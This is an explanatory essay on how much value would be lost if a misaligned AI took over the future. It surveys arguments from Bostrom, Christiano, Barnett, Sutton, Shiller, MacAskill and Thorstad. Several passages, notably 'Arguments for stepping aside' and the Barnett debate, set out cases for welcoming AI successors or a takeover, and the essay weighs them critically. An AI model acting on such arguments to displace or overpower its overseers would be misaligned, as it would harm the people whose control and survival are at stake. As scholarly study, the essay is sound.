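Even a hedonist should hesitate before letting an AI try this, because nobody knows the smallest circuit that can feel anything. If the AI's theory of consciousness were wrong, it could convert billions of galaxies into circuits that feel no pleasure.

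### A rich society with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to his example of a rich civilisation with no conscious members, calling it "a Disneyland without children". It might have trade, science and machines far more complex than anything on Earth today, so an outside observer might take it for a triumph.

If consciousness is necessary for value, the impartial claim is true of this society, however impressive it looks. The human-standards claim may not be quite true, because people care about some things apart from experience, such as scientific discovery, and the machines would make discoveries. Someone who thinks knowledge matters even if no one ever enjoys it could find a little value there.

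The assumption about consciousness is open to question. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, interviewed by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is investigating whether a being can matter without subjective experience. If a being's desires matter morally even when it feels nothing, the society might be full of beings with interests.

People might also be wrong to expect an AI's society to be unconscious. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a very primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If both are conscious, evolution has probably produced consciousness more than once, in very different nervous systems. Yudkowsky himself gave a medium probability that a paperclip maximiser would have something like pleasure and pain, though he thought human-like boredom and a sense of humour were unlikely.

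If an AI created conscious beings by accident, its universe could be worse than worthless, because those beings might suffer. In 2017, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor suggested that an AI with no concern for suffering might create it on a huge scale. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to control worker robots or subordinate programs, the AI would have no reason to avoid it.

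Greaves points out that an unconscious AI might still create other beings with good lives. On Greaves's view, we should fundamentally want large numbers of beings with high welfare throughout the long future. That could happen even if the beings in charge had no welfare themselves. But an AI would need some reason to create such lives. It might have learned to care about welfare in training, or happy workers might be more productive. If it created them only because they were useful, there would probably be far fewer of them than if it cared about their happiness.

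Consciousness could also disappear from the society gradually, without any misaligned AI. Carlsmith has given a talk on whether good values, including concern for consciousness, would survive competition even if people had solved alignment. A civilisation that spends resources on enjoyment might lose ground to one that only expands. In the online discussion, one commenter estimated a chance of about 80% that defenders would have the advantage in space, and guessed that ignoring such rivals would therefore reduce the future's value by about 20%.

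### When would an AI be a good successor?

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people had almost entirely neglected the question of which unaligned AIs they should be happy to see flourish. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must produce a future worth more than 90.

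Many people feel that we should be pleased for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AI systems to children. He argues that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some goal distantly derived from profit. We might be able to value that, but it is far from obvious that we should.

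He also warned against confusing whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether we should welcome what it would do with the universe. A conscious AI could deserve protection from cruelty and still want to turn every star into something useless. The confusion is more dangerous because companies will be able to design AIs that seem lovable, and anyone who doubted that such an AI should inherit the universe might look heartless.

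But Christiano rejected the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He described a deliberately far-fetched way to build one, in which researchers simulate an Earth-like planet and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show the simulated people the real world and hand over control. Because these people run on computers, they can think much faster than we do, and an AI they built later would have less of an advantage over them.

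If every civilisation in the cosmos did this, they would in effect exchange planets. Each would give up its own world to a simulated civilisation, and civilisations like it would receive worlds elsewhere. Christiano thought this would be much better for everyone than accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting planets from others while keeping their own. He therefore suggested testing the simulated people first, and handing over control only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, the researchers would have to run about ten simulations to find one that did. He added that we might be inside such a test ourselves, which gives even a selfish civilisation some reason to be generous.

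The plan might recreate hundreds of millions of years of suffering, because it involves simulating the evolution of conscious animals in detail. Bostrom calls this kind of harm mind crime. One critic also doubted that the researchers could predict what the simulated people would do with real power. Christiano replied that the researchers could repeat the simulation under many conditions and ask some of the simulated people for help.

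The example is more useful as a test of partiality. The simulated people would be conscious, with a history like ours and values that evolution had shaped in a similar way. Someone who still thinks their universe would be worthless must believe that value depends on membership of our species or on our particular history. Christiano found it hard to believe that such details mattered much. He wondered whether people's lives would be less valuable if their simulated planet were 10% smaller than a real one.

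Another reader objected that we would trust these people only because we expected them to share many of our values, so they would be aligned with us in every way that mattered. This is largely a dispute about the word "aligned", because Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operators want, and the simulated civilisation would have its own plans. But the objection does limit what the example shows. Although a civilisation like ours could realise much of what humans value without taking orders from us, an AI with very different motives might not.

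Christiano guessed that good successors might recover a quarter of the value people would lose by building unaligned AI, but said he was very uncertain. He still regarded such successors as a fallback. An aligned AI would give people time to think before deciding whether to hand over the universe, which they could not take back if a successor disappointed them.

### Would AI systems produce as much value as people?

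In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett went further, arguing in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI to unaligned AI. Aligning an AI changes which preferences it has, but utilitarians care whether conscious beings get what they want or feel good, and unaligned AIs might do both.

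Barnett pointed out that an AI could have a goal that looks arbitrary and still enjoy achieving it. A person's wish for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but satisfying either wish could bring happiness. He also expects systems trained on human writing to absorb many human ideas about what matters, so that even unaligned systems would be unlikely to want anything as strange as a universe of paperclips.

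Barnett then questioned how much utilitarian value people would create. Few people are total utilitarians, and most want wealth and comfort for themselves and their families rather than a universe full of happy minds. Many also want to preserve wild nature, even though a utilitarian might prefer to use the land for computers running vast numbers of happy AIs. If people mostly wanted goods and services, whether the machines producing them were conscious would depend on efficiency, and he thinks the efficient choice would be much the same with or without alignment.

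Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. A civilisation that sets out to create good lives can produce far more well-being from the same computers than one that creates it as a by-product. Suppose it uses 99% of its resources for ordinary activity, which yields 1 unit of well-being per unit of resources, and 1% for minds designed for their own sake, which yield 10,000 per unit. That 1% would produce about 99% of the well-being. The comparison between people and AI systems would therefore depend mostly on who devoted more resources to creating good lives.

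Greenblatt expects people to do better by this measure. He thinks that many of the more thoughtful people would agree about what is good if they had time to reflect, while training might leave AI systems with distorted and oddly specific values. He suggests in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that even very rich people who never reflected would have little use for distant galaxies, and might compete for status through things like land on Earth, whose price could become extremely high. That would leave most of the universe to people who had a larger purpose for it. He acknowledged that the considerations he listed didn't make a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

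Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness someone creates out of kindness. If AI systems gave themselves extremely intense pleasure, a utilitarian should welcome it. If the AI systems in the example above spent half of their resources this way and got the same 10,000 units of well-being per unit of resources, they would produce about 50 times as much well-being as the human civilisation.

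Greenblatt doubted that they would do this, because current training seems more likely to make AI systems care about achieving certain results than about their own experiences. If he is right, a powerful AI might no more try to make itself happy than a chess program does. Neither of them could settle this by imagining the AI's universe, because the answer depends on what training produces.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah supported Greenblatt with a simple model. It assumes that a million possible value systems are compatible with broadly human ideas about morality. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including Shah's own, and gives each an equal say. In a future under human control, Shah's values would have a weight of one in 1,000. If an unaligned AI drew its values at random from the full million, Shah's values would have an average weight of one in a million.

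This is a good argument against random replacement, but Barnett did not expect AI values to be random. If the AI also held 1,000 value systems and training gave it an even chance of inheriting Shah's, the human future would be only twice as good for him, rather than 1,000 times as good. Barnett also asked why the same reasoning did not apply to future generations of humans, who will have values of their own. Shah replied that some changes in their values would worry him, but that he shared much more background with future people than with an AI.

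Barnett thinks an AI takeover would be bad mainly because it would kill people who are alive now, and he supports alignment work because it would protect them. He also rejects Christiano's argument for keeping options open, because it leaves the final decision to human values and so assumes that they are special. This objection only partly succeeds, because someone who doesn't think human values are special may still have better reasons to trust people's future judgement than an AI's, especially if nobody knows what the AI's goals are.

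### Arguments for stepping aside

Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994 suggested that artificial minds might be humanity's rightful heirs. The best-known recent defender of this idea is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

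Sutton welcomes this. He sees the design of new minds as a great step in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and the beginning of life. He suggested that people could think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified, and that to some extent they could choose which.

Even if every step of Sutton's argument is correct, it doesn't follow that the successors would live well or do anything worthwhile. Natural selection has also favoured many parasites. Anyone who takes pride in a successor needs a reason to think it is worth being proud of.

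Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* gives a more careful moral argument. Most people agree that we should not enrich ourselves by making future generations much worse off, even if our actions also change who will be born. Shiller argues that we should also be willing to make future generations much better off when this requires a fairly small sacrifice from us. Shiller concludes that if we could design artificial beings with far better lives than ours, and land and energy could support either them or our descendants but not both, we should choose the artificial beings.

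Humanity would go extinct, but nobody would have to die early. Shiller imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with the final people living comfortably among their artificial children. The proposal does not justify replacing people against their will. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty or just "the good and decent thing" to do.

One objection is that human weaknesses give our lives depth, and that perfect beings would have nothing to overcome. Shiller replies that we could give artificial beings limits and challenges too. The argument relies more heavily on two stated assumptions, that we will be able to create conscious minds with whatever morally important traits we choose, and that we could fairly easily leave out human vices such as cruelty and prejudice. Both assume that designers have almost complete control over what they make. A misaligned superintelligence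 would result from a lack of that control, so even if Shiller is right, the argument gives us no reason to welcome one.

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's more modest proposal, from 2024, was to treat artificial successors as insurance in case a catastrophe threatened humanity anyway. This doesn't ask anyone to give up their place, but it still depends on whether the successors would be worth having.

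Other critics defend partiality to our own kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent and far wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought that humans could reasonably refuse to help them, and that the relevant question would be which side you were on. Barnett regards special concern for the human species as a prejudice, much like special concern for one's own race. But loyalty to humanity may be more like parents saving their own child first, which isn't bigotry. Such loyalty can justify resisting the aliens, but it doesn't show that their universe would lack value. It therefore supports the human-standards claim but doesn't affect the impartial claim.

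An essay from Forethought on handing moral decisions to AI systems suggests a compromise in which present human values govern the region of space around us and AI systems use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. Even if people kept the whole Milky Way, the impartial side would lose very little. The essay also points out that human values will probably change enormously over long periods even if people stay in charge, so the future could become alien to us without AI control.

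### The cosmic host

The arguments so far compare an AI's values with ours, or with what is good in itself. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers what other powerful beings want. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilisations, other superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we might live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

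Bostrom argues that if the members of the host have shared norms, we might have moral reasons to respect them. Morality may consist partly of such norms, or respecting them may be a matter of ordinary courtesy. For example, a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that, even if he is strong enough to close it. There might also be moral truths that the host understands much better than we do, since its members would be far more intelligent and our species has no special claim to reliability.

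He concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on human values regardless of the consequences. This is a marked change of emphasis from his earlier work. An AI could be a good citizen without sharing human values, and serving people perfectly wouldn't be enough to make it one.

The host would probably care a great deal about whether a new AI's goals were easy to satisfy. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An AI aligned with us would share that attitude and make a good neighbour, so the host has a reason to want us to solve alignment. But he also considers the possibility that failed alignment nearly always produces the same goal, whichever civilisation fails. If the host consisted mostly of AIs with that goal, it might prefer us to fail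 too.

That possibility makes it hard to accept that morality simply consists of the host's norms. On that view, if most civilisations had accidentally created paperclip maximisers, making paperclips would be right. We might have to obey such a host for our own safety, much as people obey an occupying army, but few of us would conclude that we had been wrong about paperclips. Courtesy wouldn't make it right either, since a guest should follow the house rules only within limits.

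The appeal to the host's superior knowledge is stronger, but only if there are moral truths to know and the host cares about them. We would also need a way to find out what it thinks. Bostrom suggests imagining how things would look to observers with different evolutionary origins, and keeping resources in reserve until we know more. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle what an AI's universe would be worth. The idea of a cosmic host is mainly a reason to be less sure that human standards are final.

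### What intuitions can establish

Imaginary cases can show that a moral theory conflicts with something we believe. If you think only pleasure matters but are horrified by the pleasure circuits, you have to give up one or the other, or explain your horror away. The case doesn't have to be likely, or even possible, to show the conflict. Bostrom's unconscious society raises the same problem for anyone who judges a civilisation only by its wealth and knowledge.

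Our reactions are less reliable when familiarity affects them. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case by asking students to imagine that they had been in an experience machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, only about half chose to leave. If contact with reality were as important as Nozick believed, far more should have chosen to leave. Many people who refuse to enter the machine may do so partly because they prefer the life they already have, and a similar preference could make any universe without humans look worse than it is.

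The choice of example also affects which answer feels natural, even though paperclips, an automated PepsiCo and grown-up children can all represent the same AI whose goals nobody knows yet. It is also hard to imagine an unconscious society without picturing someone conscious in it. Intuitions about quantity are especially weak, because nobody can feel the difference between 10^34 lives and 10^58.

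Our intuitions are products of human evolution and culture. This makes them good evidence for the human-standards claim, because our horror at an AI's universe is a sign of what we value. But a paperclip maximiser capable of such feelings might be just as horrified by our universe, so our intuitions support the impartial claim only if human judgement reliably identifies what is really valuable, or if anti-realists are right that there is no value independent of our judgements.

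Real outcomes would also probably be more mixed than most of these cases. An AI might use one thousandth of the reachable stars for happy minds and the rest for pointless computation. Almost all the stars would be wasted, but by Bostrom's estimate of how many the fastest probes could reach, the happy minds would have 2 × 10^17 stars, about 800,000 times as many as there are in the Milky Way.

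## Models of future value: how much would be lost?

An AI that takes the reachable universe can destroy only the value that people would otherwise have created there. Suppose we score futures from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best future humanity could achieve. If a future led by people would score 10 and the AI's future would score 2, the takeover destroys 80% of the value people could have expected. This is only 8% of the best possible value, because people would have fallen 90 points short even without the takeover.

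| Score of the human-led future | Score of the AI's future | Loss as a share of the best possible value | Loss as a share of the human-led future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 58% | 97% |
| 10 | 2 | 8% | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 33% |

Since extinction scores 0, the last column is the fraction that Greaves compares with her threshold for an existential catastrophe. The takeover passes both of her suggested thresholds, 50% and 90%, if people would have scored 60. It passes only the lower one if they would have scored 10, and neither if they would have scored 3. If the AI's future were worth nothing, the last column would be 100% however little people would have achieved.

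### Grading possible futures

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, sorted futures into seven grades.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with human civilisations that have far fewer senseless misfortunes than ours |
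| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Rob Bensinger, who helped to write the essay and devise the grades, asked Soares how likely each grade was in four scenarios. If people solved every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, Soares was practically certain of a strong utopia. If they built a misaligned superintelligence, he gave about a 90% chance of a universe with hardly any conscious experience and about a 10% chance of something better than nothing.

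If people somehow never built superintelligence, he gave a 50% chance that an alien species would eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned alien AI would, and a 20% chance that people would keep control. If a randomly chosen alien species had its own aligned superintelligence, he mostly expected the future to be "pretty good" or "meh". He gave almost no chance of a strong dystopia in any of the four cases.

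Soares described these figures as rough, unstable and off the cuff. One reader objected that the first case is good by definition, since people who have solved every such problem have little left to get wrong. We need to compare a takeover with a less impressive human-led future, in which people control superintelligence but don't necessarily aim it at anything ideal. Most practical alignment work trains AI systems to carry out tasks as their users want, and a company could use a perfectly obedient system just to increase its profits. Comparing a takeover with Soares's best case gives the largest possible loss, which may be much larger than the loss we should expect.

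### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) separates the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, which he calls Surviving, from the expected value of the future if it does, which he calls Flourishing. His own estimates are close to 80% or more for Surviving and 10% or less for Flourishing.

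The percentages for Flourishing refer to a "best feasible future", one in which things go better than in 99.99% of possible cases. A future has 10% of that value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. This standard is demanding. If a future with a hundred billion free and happy people, no war, very little suffering and a restored natural world scores 10%, then a gamble with an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.

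They give two main reasons for the low score. The first is that very good futures are a narrow target. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, often without recognising them as wrongs. A rich future society could make errors just as large. It might treat billions of conscious digital minds as property, or give them all votes and soon find that they controlled everything. Each choice would be a disaster according to some serious moral views. The second reason is that future people probably won't aim at the target, because they may be mistaken about what is good or may not care enough to pursue it.

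A toy model shows how a single error could destroy most of a future's value. The model treats that value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, as in the multiplicative version of Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. If the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

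This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason well about other things too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would be worth 1/6, or about 0.17, which is more than five times its worth if they were independent. Real factors are presumably somewhere between independent and identical, but nobody knows where.

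MacAskill uses his two figures to compare the possible gains. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The ratio is 361 with S at 95% and F at 5%, but only about 1.9 with S at 65% and F at 50%. In an online discussion, MacAskill considered someone who thinks there is a 90% risk of AI takeover and that other problems would halve the value of what remained. For that person, the future is worth 5% of its potential value. Solving the AI problem would raise this to 50%, and solving only the other problems would raise it to 10%. Halving both would raise it to 41%, which might well be easier than eliminating either. These figures measure only how much there is to gain, and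 MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can improve Flourishing as the strongest objection to his view.

We also can't read the ratio of 36 as a comparison between preventing a takeover and improving human rule. A supplement to the essays, written with the economist Philip Trammell, counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. So a future controlled by an AI and worth 2% would count as survival with poor flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that this is unintuitive, but found it hard to draw a clear line between futures that people control and those they don't.

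Their supplement gives another reason to doubt that we can use an average human-led future as the baseline. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if we learn that only a successful intervention prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. The same reasoning applies to a takeover that does happen. On these invented figures, an AI-led future worth 2% would be slightly better than the expected human future it replaced.

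There could also be a link in the other direction. If extremely efficient AI programs are possible, a takeover is more likely, but people who avoided one could also create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker, though they call this debatable.

The loss also depends on whether aliens would use the resources instead. Suppose a human-led future would be worth 10, and aliens would use the same resources equally well. If people died out, aliens might settle half the region and create value worth 5. A paperclip maximiser from Earth would compete with them for that half, and if they split it evenly, the aliens would create only 2.5. The loss would then be 5 from extinction and 7.5 from the takeover. MacAskill and Trammell guess that there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our region if nobody from Earth did.

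### Are there only two kinds of future?

This arithmetic would be largely unnecessary if nearly every future were either excellent or almost worthless, because a takeover that led to a worthless future would then destroy either nearly everything or hardly anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy and argues that Bostrom's maxipok rule depends on it. More precisely, the claim is that the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with little probability between them, and that nothing we do can move the future outside these clusters. The paper examines three arguments for Dichotomy.

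In one model, any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many such civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilisation that had achieved 1% of the possible value would be on its way to 90%.

Wealth might produce this effect even if people are mostly selfish. Suppose such a person's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. Once they have spent 1,000 units on themselves, another unit gives them more satisfaction if they spend it on doing good. With a fortune of a million units, they would spend 99.9% of it on doing good.

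But some selfish desires may never be satisfied. A person might want to live as long as physically possible, or to collect galaxies. Two people who each want to be the richest in the universe can compete forever. People who spend their fortunes on moral aims may have the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a god who doesn't exist. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The possibility of even one such dictator is a serious problem for the idea that every surviving civilisation converges on the good.

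Another argument is that value has an upper limit. Adding more happy people might always make the world better, but by less and less, so that total value approaches the limit. If the limit is fairly low, almost any pleasant future comes close to it. This fits many people's intuitions, since hardly anyone would exchange a guaranteed future of a hundred billion flourishing people for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

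The ceiling has to be in a narrow range, though, low enough for most surviving futures to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't already there. The value of what we do would also depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets, even though that number seems irrelevant. If there are a great many, anything humanity adds is tiny compared with the total, and over such a small part of the curve each addition is worth about as much as the last. The ceiling would then make little practical difference to how we valued extra happy lives.

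A ceiling on goodness doesn't imply a limit on badness either. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a solar system full of beings in agony, and calls it plausible that ten times as many would be ten times as bad. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If one good solar system were nearly as good as anything could be, but the badness of suffering kept adding up across all of them, the worst future would be over 10^22 times as bad as the best would be good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would then give humanity's survival a negative expected value, which contradicts maxipok, the principle the argument was meant to support.

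Anyone who doubts that the case of the comfortable survivors is a catastrophe can probably best explain that doubt by supposing that value has a low ceiling, since a flourishing Earth might already come close to that ceiling.

### How much better are the best uses?

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. For a hedonist, it might be the most efficient pleasure circuit. If other good uses produced on average less than a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that didn't set out to make valorium would produce almost no value by comparison.

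The relevant comparison is between the best use of matter and the uses that future people are likely to choose. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't settle this, because people can deliberately choose rare arrangements. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though nearly all arrangements of matter are not working cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical strength of the light or sound, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly. Pleasure could still differ enormously between kinds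 of experience, such as eating ice cream and holding one's newborn child, even if it rises slowly within each kind.

You can also test your own preferences. Would you rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years of neutral experience? Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. If you would choose the ten years, you apparently don't think the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as your own best moments. But nobody has had the best possible experience, and evolution didn't select for people being as happy as they could be. The paper takes no position on this argument.

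### Dividing the universe

Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, the future's value could fall outside both clusters, because different groups could control different parts of space. Suppose one group gets 30% of the reachable stars and makes valorium, while the others get a thousandth as much value per star from the remaining 70%. The total is 30.07% of the maximum. A slightly different agreement about who settled where could make it 29% or 35%. Individuals could also divide their own resources between selfish and moral aims.

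This is the paper's strongest objection to Dichotomy, and it also works against convergence if some groups never converge. It is less decisive if value has a low upper limit, because one well-run region might be enough to reach it. But the other groups could create suffering, and if suffering had no limit, the total value could be anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

The first settlers' shares might never change, because a star system may be easy to defend. An attacker has to cross light years, and the defenders can surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants.

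Dividing the universe is least likely in Bostrom's scenario, where a single AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and nobody is left to share with. So the objection may apply more to human-led futures than to the AI's. An AI's future could be almost certain to have a value near zero, while the value of human-led futures could fall anywhere in the range. The loss from a takeover would then vary just as widely.

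Uncertainty about these questions also counts against Dichotomy. If we think there is a 50% chance that futures form two clusters and a 50% chance that they are spread evenly, our overall forecast still has plenty of probability in the middle. A defender could reply that if the two-cluster view is true, the best futures are so much better that they should dominate our thinking anyway. But by the same reasoning, a view on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better than ordinary ones would dominate a view on which they are a thousand times better, and a factor of ten billion would dominate both. The expected value would then depend on the most extreme hypothesis we considered.

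### Splitting an act's impact in two

If there are futures of many different values, an act can matter by making catastrophe less likely or by improving the futures without one. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. With x for the act and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful, *Beyond Existential Risk* writes the act's total impact as

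(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term comes from the change in the chance of catastrophe, and the second from the change in the value of a future without one.

In the paper's example of a strong world government, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The first term is therefore +0.01 and the second is −0.05, for a total of −0.04.

The formula also applies to AI policy. Suppose governments merged all advanced AI research into one tightly guarded project. This might cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 10%, but concentrate power so much that the value of a human-led future fell from 10% to 8% of the best possible. If a takeover would be worth nothing, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = +0.01 and the second is 0.9 × (−0.02) = −0.018, so on these invented figures the project would be a mistake. If the value of the human-led future fell only to 9.5%, the second term would be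 −0.0045 and the project would be worthwhile.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that setting the second term to zero wouldn't support maxipok either. Some people would do so because they think that, apart from extinction, nothing we do now will matter in a million years. But if values and institutions never last that long, the only thing worth protecting is the survival of civilisation that began with humans. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would have preserved that, so we would have no special long-term reason to prevent a takeover. Anyone who thinks an AI could lock in bad values for billions of years must accept that people might also lock in better or worse ones.

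### If the danger never ends

Thorstad questions whether humanity has such a long future to lose. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same probability r of ending in extinction. If people survive this century, they gain v and then face the same prospects again. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

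If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 20% per century, the future's expected value is equal to that of only four centuries like this one, and a takeover today would destroy that much. If the risk stays at 0.1%, the figure is 999 centuries. Bostrom's calculations for human life on Earth assumed another ten million centuries.

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a fraction f adds fr(v + V), and since v + V equals v/r, the gain is just fv. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Pessimists about existential risk therefore have no more to gain from the same proportional cut than optimists do, although they often think the danger makes it more important to act.

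Thorstad allows for centuries to become more valuable over time. Suppose the nth century from now is worth n² times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by 10% would then be worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk per century is 20%, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%, so reducing risk is worth far less to a pessimist who believes the higher figure. If centuries don't grow in value, even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would be worth only 45 present centuries to that pessimist.

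The pessimist's best answer is that we live in an unusually dangerous time, and that the risk will fall sharply if we survive it. The table shows how much a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, as a multiple of the present century's value, if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
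|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the value to be very large, the danger has to pass soon and the later risk has to be tiny. Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds to expect both. Writers such as Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk by that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies eventually spend so much on safety that the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. He adds that safety research can create risks too, since a machine for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

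Thorstad deliberately sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance if a single well-intentioned superintelligence managed the other risks. This omission matters here because most of the human-led futures that people fear losing to a misaligned AI are ones that an aligned AI helps to protect.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad posted on an effective altruism forum, takes up that argument. We run the risk of nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, but we may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible to build. The author gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence or the settlement of space, will make humanity safe for good.

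Even a small chance that the risk later falls sharply makes reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that after this century the risk falls to 0.01% per century, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. The future after this century is worth 0.05 × 9,999 + 0.95 × 4, or about 504 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 10 centuries, roughly a hundred times as much as in the simple model.

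Uncertainty about the risk itself has a similar effect. If constant risks of 20% and 0.1% per century are equally likely, the future is worth the average of 4 and 999 centuries, or about 502. Averaging the two risks first would give a risk of about 10% and a future worth only 9 centuries. In the discussion of the reply, a commenter criticised Thorstad for neglecting this uncertainty and preferred Tarsney's work on the long-term future, which takes it into account.

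Thorstad has responded elsewhere that it is too easy to defend a surprising claim by assigning it a modest probability without much new evidence. This is a fair criticism of the 5% figure. But a critic who treats the chance of lasting safety as negligible also needs evidence, and forecasting that risk will stay at 20% for ever is equally bold. Mathematically, even a small chance of lasting safety could account for nearly all the expected value, but the calculation doesn't establish whether that chance is 5% or one in a million.

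Permanent danger would also change how a human future compares with an AI's. Suppose people faced a 20% risk every century, while an AI with careful error correction faced only 0.1%. If each century of the AI's rule were worth just 1% of a present human century, its future would be worth about 10 present human centuries and the human future only 4. The takeover would then have destroyed value only if people could have become much safer, or if a century of the AI's rule were worth even less than 1% of a human one.

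### What is measured and what is guessed

Estimates of the number of reachable stars rest on measured distances and galaxy counts, and on assumptions about dark energy and the speed of probes. Craters and fossils provide some evidence about how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The survey of intense experiences recorded people's reports, but we can't infer from them how good an experience might be for a mind unlike ours.

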